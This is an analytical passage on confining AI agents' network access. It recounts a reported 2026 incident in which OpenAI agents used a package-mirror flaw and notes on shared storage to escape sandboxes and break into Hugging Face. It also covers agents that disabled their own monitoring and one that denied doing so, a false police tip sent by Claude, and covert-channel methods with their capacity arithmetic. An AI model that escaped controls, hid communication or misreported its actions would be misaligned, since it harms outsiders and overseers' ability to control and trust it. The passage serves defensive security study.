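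Limits on quantity help when the harm comes from repetition. If a database failure causes checkout errors, an agent might keep restarting the checkout program and make things worse, even though the rules permit each restart. Podala Narasimha adds a circuit breaker, which stops the agent after several failed repairs and calls a person. GitHub's limit on pull requests likewise prevents an agent from flooding a project, but it doesn't help if one of the three permitted requests contains a back door and a reviewer accepts it.

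## Package mirrors and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a package mirror to reach the internet, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face. A mirror looks like one of the safer services to connect to a sandbox because agents can get libraries from it without the sandbox ever contacting a public registry. OpenAI gave its agents the mirror partly for this reason.

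### What a mirror does

Operators can fill a mirror in advance with packages they have chosen, and it then needs no outside connection while agents are working. Many mirrors instead fetch packages on demand, so operators don't have to predict what every agent will need. When a sandbox requests a package the mirror doesn't have, the mirror downloads it from the public registry and stores a copy for later requests.

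With a package mirror, the firewall around the sandbox needs to allow only one internal destination. Installations are faster and keep working when a public registry is down, which matters to a company that runs thousands of sandboxes at once. The operator can also hold back packages that seem dangerous.

A proxy that only compares names with an allowlist doesn't need to store anything about a request after allowing or refusing it. A package mirror is a much larger program. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory, which handles several package formats, manages accounts and permissions, and can run scripts that administrators add. JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities* also covers flaws in components bundled with Artifactory, although JFrog judged that some of these didn't affect it.

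A mirror also stores packages for many sandboxes. If an agent changes a stored package, every sandbox that later installs it gets the changed version. A simple filter doesn't carry this risk because it doesn't supply packages.

The most dangerous difference is the mirror's own connection to the internet. The firewall around a sandbox permits a request to the mirror, which is an internal server. The mirror then opens a second connection, which the sandbox's rules don't cover. An agent that can choose where that second connection goes has the mirror's internet access as well as its own. Anderson's panel found the same kind of gap in GCOS III.

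### OpenAI's design before the incident

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a research environment that gave each run its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled each container's network separately from the container itself. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access or tools. Others could install packages through OpenAI's internal Artifactory server. OpenAI could also connect a run to WebCache, a service that provided internet content under central rules that were stricter for some work.

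These controls were meant to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic, block prohibited sites and show which model did what on the network. Many runs logged in to the mirror with the same credential, which made it harder to trace activity to a particular model.

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it called the test environment "highly isolated" and said that agents' only network access was to install packages. The sandbox's own connections were limited in this way, but the server they went to could reach the internet, so the isolation depended on that server.

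OpenAI had thought hard about the sandbox itself. According to The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on 1 July about designing sandboxes for agents, in which he argued for using microVMs (small virtual machines) instead of containers. The Stack concluded from OpenAI's early statements that the sandbox design wasn't the problem. The later technical report is less favourable, because agents broke out of their containers on 9 July and OpenAI made microVMs compulsory for all such research work only after the incident.

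### From the first file to the first alarm

Agents wrote their first known file to the Artifactory server on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident. The agent tried to get Artifactory to fetch the documents and failed, but it wrote a file to the server in the process.

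Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note on the server asking for it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The shared credential allowed the agents to write files, so they didn't need to exploit any flaw.

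By 26 May agents had also found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory. This was a server-side request forgery flaw, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests that the attacker couldn't make directly. Agents shared what they learned about the flaw on the message board.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated project misused WebCache. They found access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to write to Hugging Face through the cache. Within an hour of the first write, they were running a small program on Hugging Face that forwarded their requests to other sites. OpenAI found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion.

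One of OpenAI's teams noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. The company still began training another experimental model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which takes its dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI trained this model to be highly persistent and never intended to release it. The model could reach Artifactory and read messages that earlier agents had left there.

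On 26 June, agents in a test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the test and recognised that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

### The repair and the return to the internet

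The agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, which came online early on 6 July. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make.

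The repairs worked against the known flaws. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed that day, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. But shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the mirror came back online, agents found another way through it and reached a public bug tracker.

The rebuild had erased the old messages, but it couldn't remove what the persistent model had learned from training while the message board and the route to the internet were both available. OpenAI reviewed one of its training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common as training went on. The company thinks training reinforced the behaviour. Later on 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages on the server, this time without a credential.

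On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that held their sandboxes. One then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, even though the agent had already escaped its container. The agent got out through Artifactory, the package mirror, instead.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next day, agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded datasets to run their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several clusters. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

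Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

Meanwhile, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI discovered this after an alert on 19 July about unusual use of credentials linked to Artifactory. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. On 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

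METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents involved. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR had to use AI tools for much of its analysis, which it says are often unreliable, and its data missed a small fraction of the activity.

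### Why the agents looked for a way out

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible, because not every vulnerability allows this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) found that none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

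Some of this difference would exist anyway, since an agent that has finished its task has no reason to ask for help. But the incidents in May fit the same pattern. Both agents had tasks that depended on files they couldn't get. An operator who cuts off a sandbox therefore has to check that its tasks are still possible, or let the agent report a broken task without losing reward for stopping. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards such reports.

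The agents were also unusually persistent. They were more likely to use the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and it had allowed some of them far more than its customers can use.

OpenAI first said that agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR believes they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet might not have prevented the attack.

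OpenAI ran the models without its product safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Even that reduction might not have prevented an escape, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one that found a way out could tell the rest.

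### The weaknesses in the design

The table lists changes OpenAI could have made and the effect each would probably have had by itself. These effects are inferences from the company's account.

| Change | What it would have prevented | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sandboxes from writing to the mirror | The message boards on the mirror | Internet access through flaws in the mirror |
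| Give each run its own credential | Activity that responders couldn't trace to a run | The July message board, which needed no credential |
| Give each run its own mirror | Messages between runs through the mirror | Internet access through flaws in the mirror |
| Limit the mirror's own connection to package registries | Access to most other sites | The message boards, and misuse of the permitted registries |
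| Refuse uploads at the web cache | The writes to Hugging Face in May | Requests that send out data while appearing only to read |
| Stop a run once responders confirm a breach | Further damage by that run | Breaches that nobody notices |

Shared storage is difficult to remove from a mirror that fetches packages on demand. Each request for a new package adds to the store, even if the user has read-only permission. METR notes that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate. Some agents found out about the others by seeing the others' downloads, before any of them tried to communicate.

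Stored data can also make a temporary break-in last. On 19 July, agents powered by a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had stolen and left in the mirror's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. At another point, agents replaced a trusted container image in the cache with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any run used it.

The shared credential made matters worse because it let agents write to common storage and, in June, gave them the starting point for gaining administrator rights. Giving each run its own read-only credential would have been a modest precaution, but it wouldn't have fixed the flaws in the software that checked credentials.

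Those flaws are hard to eliminate in a program as large as Artifactory. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* reports that JFrog fixed nine on 27 July and credited eight of them to OpenAI's researchers. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that repair speed is now the leading factor in security, and points out that OpenAI was running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. Fast repairs protect other customers once someone has found a flaw, but they can't protect the organisation where attackers first use it. In July, the agents found the next flaw in less than two days.

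Limiting which sites the mirror could reach would probably have helped most. Artifactory needed the internet only to fetch packages, but agents used it to contact a bug tracker, a screenshot service and other unrelated sites. A separate firewall could have blocked these connections even if agents fully controlled the mirror. The firewall would still have had to allow package registries, and an agent can misuse those too, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the tests at Irregular.

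WebCache had a simpler weakness. Besides supplying stored copies, it passed requests to live sites, including requests that created new material there. Once agents could run a program on Hugging Face, that program could contact other sites for them, so a rule that allowed Hugging Face effectively allowed those sites too.

The technical failures persisted partly because warnings didn't stop the runs. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in late May, and responders saw it again on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Yet the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its importance. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its approach to training could lead to such an incident.

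OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the alarm in June came much earlier and did not prevent the break-in.

### The August redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped all outbound network access from its research sandboxes as an initial measure. It also blocked access to Artifactory, which it later removed from this environment.

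OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out the principle behind the new design, which is that compromising one run or one supporting service must not by itself give an agent unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. In the old design, a single flaw in the mirror was enough to give an agent such access.

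The technical report of 26 August adds that technical controls must block both direct and transitive internet access for high-risk or untrusted work, except through a cached internet service for tasks that need it. Other research may also use this service and have it fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval.

Checking for transitive access takes more work than checking a firewall rule. An operator has to list every service the sandbox can contact, then every service those can contact, and continue until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the list, the agent may have a way out. Most services on the list won't forward an agent's requests when they work properly, but in its new rule OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any of them. By that standard, a mirror that fetches on demand fails unless something else controls its outside connection. Similarly, the cached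 internet service is safe for high-risk work only if an agent's request can't make it contact a live site.

High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine behind two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the surrounding cluster. OpenAI also wants to prevent agents and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, because on 19 July agents that had gained control of a cluster created connections that could have exposed part of it to the internet.

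If both layers allow traffic to the same service, a flaw in that service can defeat both. OpenAI is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, and it uses its own models to look for gaps.

The company also changed how it responds to alarms. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule like this would have stopped the test on 27 June, because responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

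OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and network controls, and later reported that its large frontier training run did not restart until 28 August.

The redesign didn't prevent the DNS failure of 20 September. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* attributes it to a misconfigured DNS resolver, the server that looks up domain names, which gave a research model limited access to the live internet. A resolver is therefore a possible route out.

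### Whether the agents needed a caching proxy

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack in July that giving the agents a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for downloading packages. He proposed that agents send their requests to human operators or to other agents, who would put the packages in a read-only location. He also pointed to hardware data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction and are used in high-security tests.

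A read-only store would have removed both the shared writing space and the outbound connection. It would have suited ExploitGym, which has a fixed set of tasks, because OpenAI could have stocked it with common tools before the test. An agent that needed anything else would have had to wait or manage without it. That would have been acceptable in a test of hacking ability where the operator had deliberately turned off other safeguards.

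Keirstead's method is harder to apply to training. People can't review requests from tens of thousands of agents quickly enough, and an agent reviewing them would need its own outside connection, which could make it the next target. A diode also causes problems, because the runtime of an agent in training has to send commands into the sandbox and get the results back.

Keirstead also said that OpenAI seemed not to be monitoring the environment. The company's later report contradicts this. OpenAI had alarms, but its responders let the tests continue or restarted them.

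In September, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer responded on X to frequent demands that the company simply disconnect its models, explaining why this was difficult. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports the engineer's explanation that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. The engineer still thought the problem was solvable.

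Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the extra safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. His objection concerns whole data centres and barely applies to Keirstead's read-only store, because a company can disconnect a package server from the internet without disconnecting its researchers.

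The engineer's point about scale is stronger. If thousands of people keep changing what agents need, a store stocked in advance will often lack something, and researchers will ask for exceptions. Even so, OpenAI has moved towards Keirstead's position. It removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, and later, in October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company's frontier models would train without the live internet.

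## Replacing the live web with a stored copy

A package store that an operator fills in advance needs no internet connection while agents are working. The operator can also collect web pages in advance and keep them in an archive on internal servers. Agents can search the archive and follow links within it, but their requests never reach the real sites. OpenAI now trains its most capable models with this kind of archive instead of the live web.

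### How a stored copy answers a request

To make a stored copy, the operator runs a crawler, a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. The crawler runs outside the sandbox, with an internet connection, before any agent starts work. For each page it saves the address, the date and whatever the site sent back, including the images and scripts that a browser needs to display the page. Indexing software then builds one list of where each address is stored in the archive and another of which pages contain each word. The operator copies the archive and both lists to servers with no route to the internet.

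Suppose an agent has to find out when a bridge opened. It sends a few words to a search tool, which looks them up in the word list, ranks the matching pages and returns their titles and addresses with short extracts. The agent requests one of these addresses. The server finds it in the address list and returns the page as it was on the day the crawler visited. If the agent follows a link to a page the crawler never collected, it gets an error.

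The agent can use an ordinary browser and real addresses, because the sandbox's network sends every web request to the archive server. For encrypted sites, the server needs a certificate that programs in the sandbox accept, as a proxy does when it intercepts TLS traffic.

An ordinary web cache works much like a stored copy of the web as long as it holds the requested page. But its purpose is to save time, so it fetches any page it lacks from the live site. It therefore needs an internet connection, and an agent can influence how it uses that connection.

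| The agent's request | Ordinary cache | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|
| A page in the store | Returns it, perhaps after asking the site whether it has changed | Returns the saved version |
| A page missing from the store | Fetches it from the live site | Returns an error |
| An address into which the agent has written a message | Sends the address to the site | Returns an error |
| A form that the agent has filled in | Passes it to the site | Returns an error, or a reply from a simulated site |

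The names of these services can be misleading. OpenAI calls its stored copy "a cached version of the web", but the "cached internet service" in its August rules could fetch live pages for some research. An operator can tell which kind of service a sandbox has by requesting a page that isn't in the store and checking whether anything leaves the network.

The difference between a cache and an archive matters most when an agent takes over the server. An agent that controls a cache gains its internet connection, as OpenAI's agents did with the package mirror in July, but an archive server has no internet connection. A stored page can still contain planted instructions, since the crawler saves them with the rest of the page. An agent that obeys them may damage files in its sandbox, but it can't send data to the attacker through the archive.

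If the operator uses a log of missing pages to decide what to collect next, the crawler could give agents a slow route back to the internet. An agent could request an address containing its own text, and days later the crawler would send that text to a live site by requesting the same address. A safer approach would be for people to choose new sites by subject and never give the crawler the exact addresses that agents requested.

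### OpenAI's offline environment

OpenAI's new arrangements, described on 23 October 2026 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, cover all frontier training and most evaluations. Campbell reports that agents keep their browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but may communicate only with other authorised agents.

OpenAI gives its models access to what it calls an "offline world", which contains a very large indexed collection of web pages. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* adds that the company also uses simulated internet environments. Some of OpenAI's models power products such as Dots, an agent that browses and uses apps for a person. These models have to practise filling in forms and pressing buttons, which they can't do with saved pages alone because no server responds. A simulated shop can accept an order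 and show a confirmation without charging anyone.

Like proxy settings, the archive doesn't confine the agent by itself, so other controls have to block every other route to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three layers: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* also mentions identity checks, traffic filters, network segmentation, and systems that halt a run when they detect dangerous activity. OpenAI wants the boundary to hold even against an agent that tries long and skilfully to break it.

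The cluster still has some outside connections, which OpenAI says it needs to run and monitor experiments. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication after the July incident. Agents aren't supposed to use these services to reach the internet, but the services have connections of their own, so they raise the same problem of transitive access as the package mirror did.

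### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, a research model in training got outside the offline world because name lookups in its environment still reached the live internet. The offline world was already in place at the time, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), although some news reports present it as the company's response to the incident.

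Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that OpenAI staff received a top-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the model's first reply from outside, and that a reviewer began examining it three minutes later. The run still continued for almost two and a half hours. A system that should have stopped it automatically failed, and someone eventually cancelled it by hand.

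The alert easily met the target in OpenAI's August rules of warning staff within 30 minutes. If staff had then kept to the 30-minute limit for clearing an alarm or pausing the run, the run would have ended about 45 minutes after the first reply. The model used the extra time to ask a public chatbot questions, which did little harm. But the July intrusion at Hugging Face spread within hours, so a delay of this length could be serious.

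OpenAI then blocked the route at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved domains and record types. It abandoned that model's training and paused frontier training until 1 October. The archive itself had worked as intended, and the failure was in a supporting service that most people wouldn't think of as web access.

### Testing the new boundaries

The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes how OpenAI red-teamed the environment during the pause by having teams of its own agents attack it. The agents ran on some of the company's most capable models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, and used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. They worked on isolated copies of the research infrastructure and tried to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries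 and communicate with agents in other sandboxes.

OpenAI made the attack easier by giving the agents source code, configuration details and documents about possible weaknesses. In some tests it also assumed that the inner defences had already failed, so an agent started outside its sandbox, unmonitored and in full control of the host machine. These tests checked whether the outer network controls could still keep it off the internet. This is a good way to test layered defences, because an attack that fails at the first layer provides no information about the second.

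The agents found weaknesses of several kinds.

| Class of weakness | What the agents achieved | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in virtual-machine software | Escape from the virtual machine to its host | Patches, and reports to the projects concerned |
| Supporting services with outside connections | Limited internet access through almost every one | Patches, tighter network rules and reports to vendors |
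| Hardware, storage and caches that sandboxes share | Exchange of test secrets between sandboxes that should have been isolated | New checks for hidden communication |

The supporting services are the most worrying, because OpenAI had kept only the connections it thought it needed, and nearly all of them had flaws. The results on hidden communication are less alarming, because in most of those tests OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a way to use it, and most of the channels were slow. The tests therefore show that agents can communicate this way when told to, but provide little evidence of how often they would try on their own. However, one channel ran through a cache in the offline web service, so agents that share the server can affect one another even when they use a stored copy of the web.

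Some of the repairs help other organisations. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor and other open-source projects. The agents also found that a bug in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data, could let attackers run their own code. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* explains that a programmer had corrected the bug in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but the project hadn't released a new version. Envoy, a widely used proxy, was among the affected programs, so an operator could have kept it fully up to date and still had the bug.

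OpenAI concluded that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without its monitors noticing. This is consistent with the flaws in the supporting services, because a route can exist but be difficult to use or easy to notice. However, the environment's safety then depends partly on monitoring, which can detect an escape without stopping it. On 20 September, the monitors worked but the run continued.

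Agents might also avoid notice altogether. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

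OpenAI also expects future models to find weaknesses nobody knows about yet, so it has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming. The results now form part of its safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. The paper proposes that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without such documentation, which would make an insecure environment a reason not to train. The company admits that its documents don't yet meet the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

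### Anthropic's restriction of live access

Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations* reports that the company will keep the restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline.

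Anthropic made the change after finding that Claude models had misused real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used that flaw to finish its calculations. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins it reported in July and September. It attributes most of the misuse to persistence, meaning that the model worked around an obstacle when it couldn't complete the task as given.

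Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two other cases that show how easily a test can affect real people. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. When it reached a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip. The department's filter marked the message as spam, but Anthropic didn't discover it for more than two months. In the other case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

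In the second case, Anthropic had supplied a practice form, but the sandbox could still reach the real one, so a technical fault or a stray click was enough to turn an exercise into a real submission. With a stored copy and no route to the live web, the same mistake would have produced an error, and the false tip would not have been delivered, whatever the model intended.

Anthropic has also built tools that detect and block unsafe behaviour on the web. In the company's tests, they stopped every reported case, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools would handle new ones. Keeping the evaluations offline is sensible in the meantime.

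### The costs of working offline

A stored page goes out of date as soon as the real one changes. This hardly matters for questions with fixed answers. Using a stored copy can even help, because every model in a comparison sees the same pages and a researcher can repeat the test a year later. But researchers can't use an archive from March to train a model to follow news in June or check whether a shop still has something in stock.

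Missing pages cause more trouble because, besides lowering scores, they can give persistent agents a reason to test the boundary, as the missing files did in May. In the September incident, according to Diario TI, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and it looked for other ways to search only after its search tool returned nothing useful.

The operator can avoid impossible tasks by first solving every task on the live web and saving each page the solution used. But an archive made only this way would contain few irrelevant pages, so finding the answer would be much easier than on the real web. The operator also has to include plenty of plausible pages that don't help, which makes the archive larger and more expensive to collect.

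Some tasks need a working service, such as a map, a flight search or the university's analysis tool, which calculates its answer from what the visitor enters. Nobody can save every possible answer in advance. An operator can run a private copy of the software if the owner makes it available, or build a simulation. The simulation will probably be simpler than the original, so a model may learn habits that work in the simulation but fail on the real site. If neither option is practical, the operator has to drop the task, as Anthropic did with some evaluations.

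An archive can also contain the answers to the tests. If a crawler had saved the GitHub pages that General Reasoning's agents used to cheat, the same solutions would be available offline. The operator has better remedies with an archive than with the live web, though, and can search the whole archive for a known answer before the test and remove the pages that contain it, or use only pages saved before the answer was published. The search may miss pages that give the answer in different words. When thousands of tasks share an archive, the operator may also have to hide different pages for each task, because a page that gives away one answer may be necessary background for another.

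Perhaps the largest burden, which the anonymous OpenAI engineer pointed to, is supplying so many changing environments. A researcher who could once let an agent download what it needed now has to know in advance what it will need and add that to the archive. InfoCom reports that nearly every post by the engineer drew five to ten comments telling OpenAI just to disconnect its models. The engineer thought these comments showed a gap between the public's understanding and the conditions in which laboratories work.

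OpenAI's experience supports the engineer. In August, the company said that stricter isolation had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many jobs remained paused until staff had moved them to the new environment, starting with safety and alignment work. The archive accounts for only part of the total cost and delay of isolation.

Steven Adler had raised the difficulty of moving researchers into the data centres. OpenAI avoided this by letting researchers control their experiments remotely while restricting the models to an offline environment. However, remote work and monitoring need outside connections, which agents may be able to misuse.

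Adler also argues that a company acting alone might gain too little. That argument is strong if the goal is to slow a dangerous race, which one company can't do by itself, but weaker if the goal is to stop a company's agents from breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and each of them would have been better off without it, whatever OpenAI's competitors did. OpenAI is also not acting entirely alone now, since Anthropic has a restriction too, though Anthropic's covers evaluations while OpenAI's also covers training.

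The main argument for going offline is that it protects outsiders without relying on the model's judgement or on how fast staff respond, both of which proved unreliable in 2026. The drawbacks fall mostly on the company training the model, which also gets most of the benefit of training, whereas a live connection puts part of the risk on website owners who never agreed to take part.

### Agents that work for users

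A stored copy is much less useful after training, when the agent's work consists of using live sites. Someone who asks an agent to book a train needs a real seat, and a simulated confirmation would be worse than an error. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* therefore advises customers who run agents in their own sandboxes to allow outbound traffic only to approved destinations. This is an ordinary allowlist, which limits the sites an agent can reach without replacing them.

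Training can do without live web pages because the result of each task has no value in itself. If a page is missing, the agent loses one attempt, and the developer can repair or discard the task. Developers also have more reason to be cautious during training. The model may not have finished its safety training, and OpenAI deliberately exposes such models to adversarial conditions. It also runs them in very large numbers, so even rare behaviour can occur often.

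OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI employees, and another before its public release. During research, the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend) and on controls in the surrounding software.

The middle stage has already run into a problem. Clubic reports that in early October, two of OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring of their own work during internal programming tasks. One switched off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its monitoring component and then denied doing so. OpenAI concluded that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them. Cutting off the internet wouldn't have prevented this,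 because the agents were changing code they had been asked to work on.

Offline training may also leave a model poorly prepared for deployment, when it will first submit forms that have real consequences. Forms submitted offline reach nobody, so a model that submits them too readily does no harm and isn't penalised unless the developer scores it for this. On the live web, the same habit can send a false report to the police. To discourage it, the developer can record what the model submits to a simulated site and penalise any submission that the user's instructions didn't allow.

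## What permitted traffic can still carry

An agent that works on live sites needs some of its requests to reach them. Even a proxy that applies every rule correctly lets information out, because the agent chooses which permitted requests to make and when. The replies also bring in whatever the permitted sites contain.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The outbound half of this problem, data leaks, is much older than AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, such as a program that calculates a company's wages. The customer can keep the program away from other files, but it has to read the wage records. Wrong results would give the customer evidence for a complaint, but the customer would probably never know if the program secretly passed the records to its owner. The confinement problem is how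 to prevent such leaks from any program, even one written to leak.

Lampson sorted possible leaks into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is something the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a file. OpenAI's agents used one when they left notes for each other on the package mirror.

A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for running the program, which its owner has to receive. If the program can influence the amount, it can encode data in the digits. An agent's requests to a permitted site are a legitimate channel too.

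Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for things not meant to carry information at all, though later writers usually include storage channels. A program might switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while another program on the same computer measures the changes in speed. Such a channel may be very slow and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero.

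His first remedy was total isolation, where the confined program calls no other program. He considered this impractical because even harmless-looking calls to the operating system can leak data. A weaker rule, transitivity, lets the program call others as long as the customer also confines any they don't trust. OpenAI's package mirror broke this rule because it had its own route to the internet.

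Under the weaker rule, trusted programs remain unconfined, so they have to block every leak themselves. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. For example, a cache is supposed to return a page faster the second time, but one user can infer from the difference in speed what another has requested.

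Lampson proposed masking legitimate and covert channels, so that the customer determines everything the program puts into them. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from the owner's published prices, and the owner could refuse the job. A proxy's operator could mask requests by writing all of them in advance. This might work for installing a fixed list of software, but an agent doing research has to choose each page after reading the last one.

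Masking a covert channel may require slowing the program down or creating pointless disk activity to hide its behaviour. In a 1975 reply to Lampson, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued that engineers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert ones would be unreasonably burdensome. For agents, closing even the legitimate channel is a serious restriction, because requests are a large part of their work. Lampson also offered a less demanding option, accepting some leakage and limiting its rate.

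### How much a choice of address can carry

Suppose a proxy permits two pages on a site, and the site's owner can see each visit. A program in the sandbox could request the first page to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. Both requests obey the rules, so even a proxy that works perfectly would forward them, and the owner would receive one bit per request.

With N permitted addresses, each request can stand for any of N values. A series of k requests can therefore take N^k different forms. Since b bits can distinguish 2^b possibilities, the series carries at most log2(N^k) bits, which equals k × log2 N. If the agent makes r requests a second, the upper bound is:

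capacity = r × log2 N bits per second

For a list of 1,024 addresses, log2 N is 10, because 1,024 is 2^10. At one request a second, the limit is therefore 10 bits a second, or 108 kB a day. At ten requests a minute, it is 18 kB a day, roughly 3,000 words of plain English text.

Whether this is a serious leak depends on the secret. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 26 requests, which take less than three minutes at ten a minute. A one-gigabyte database would take about 150 years at the same rate.

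| What the agent can choose in each request | Bits per request | Most it can send in a day at one request a second | At ten requests a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
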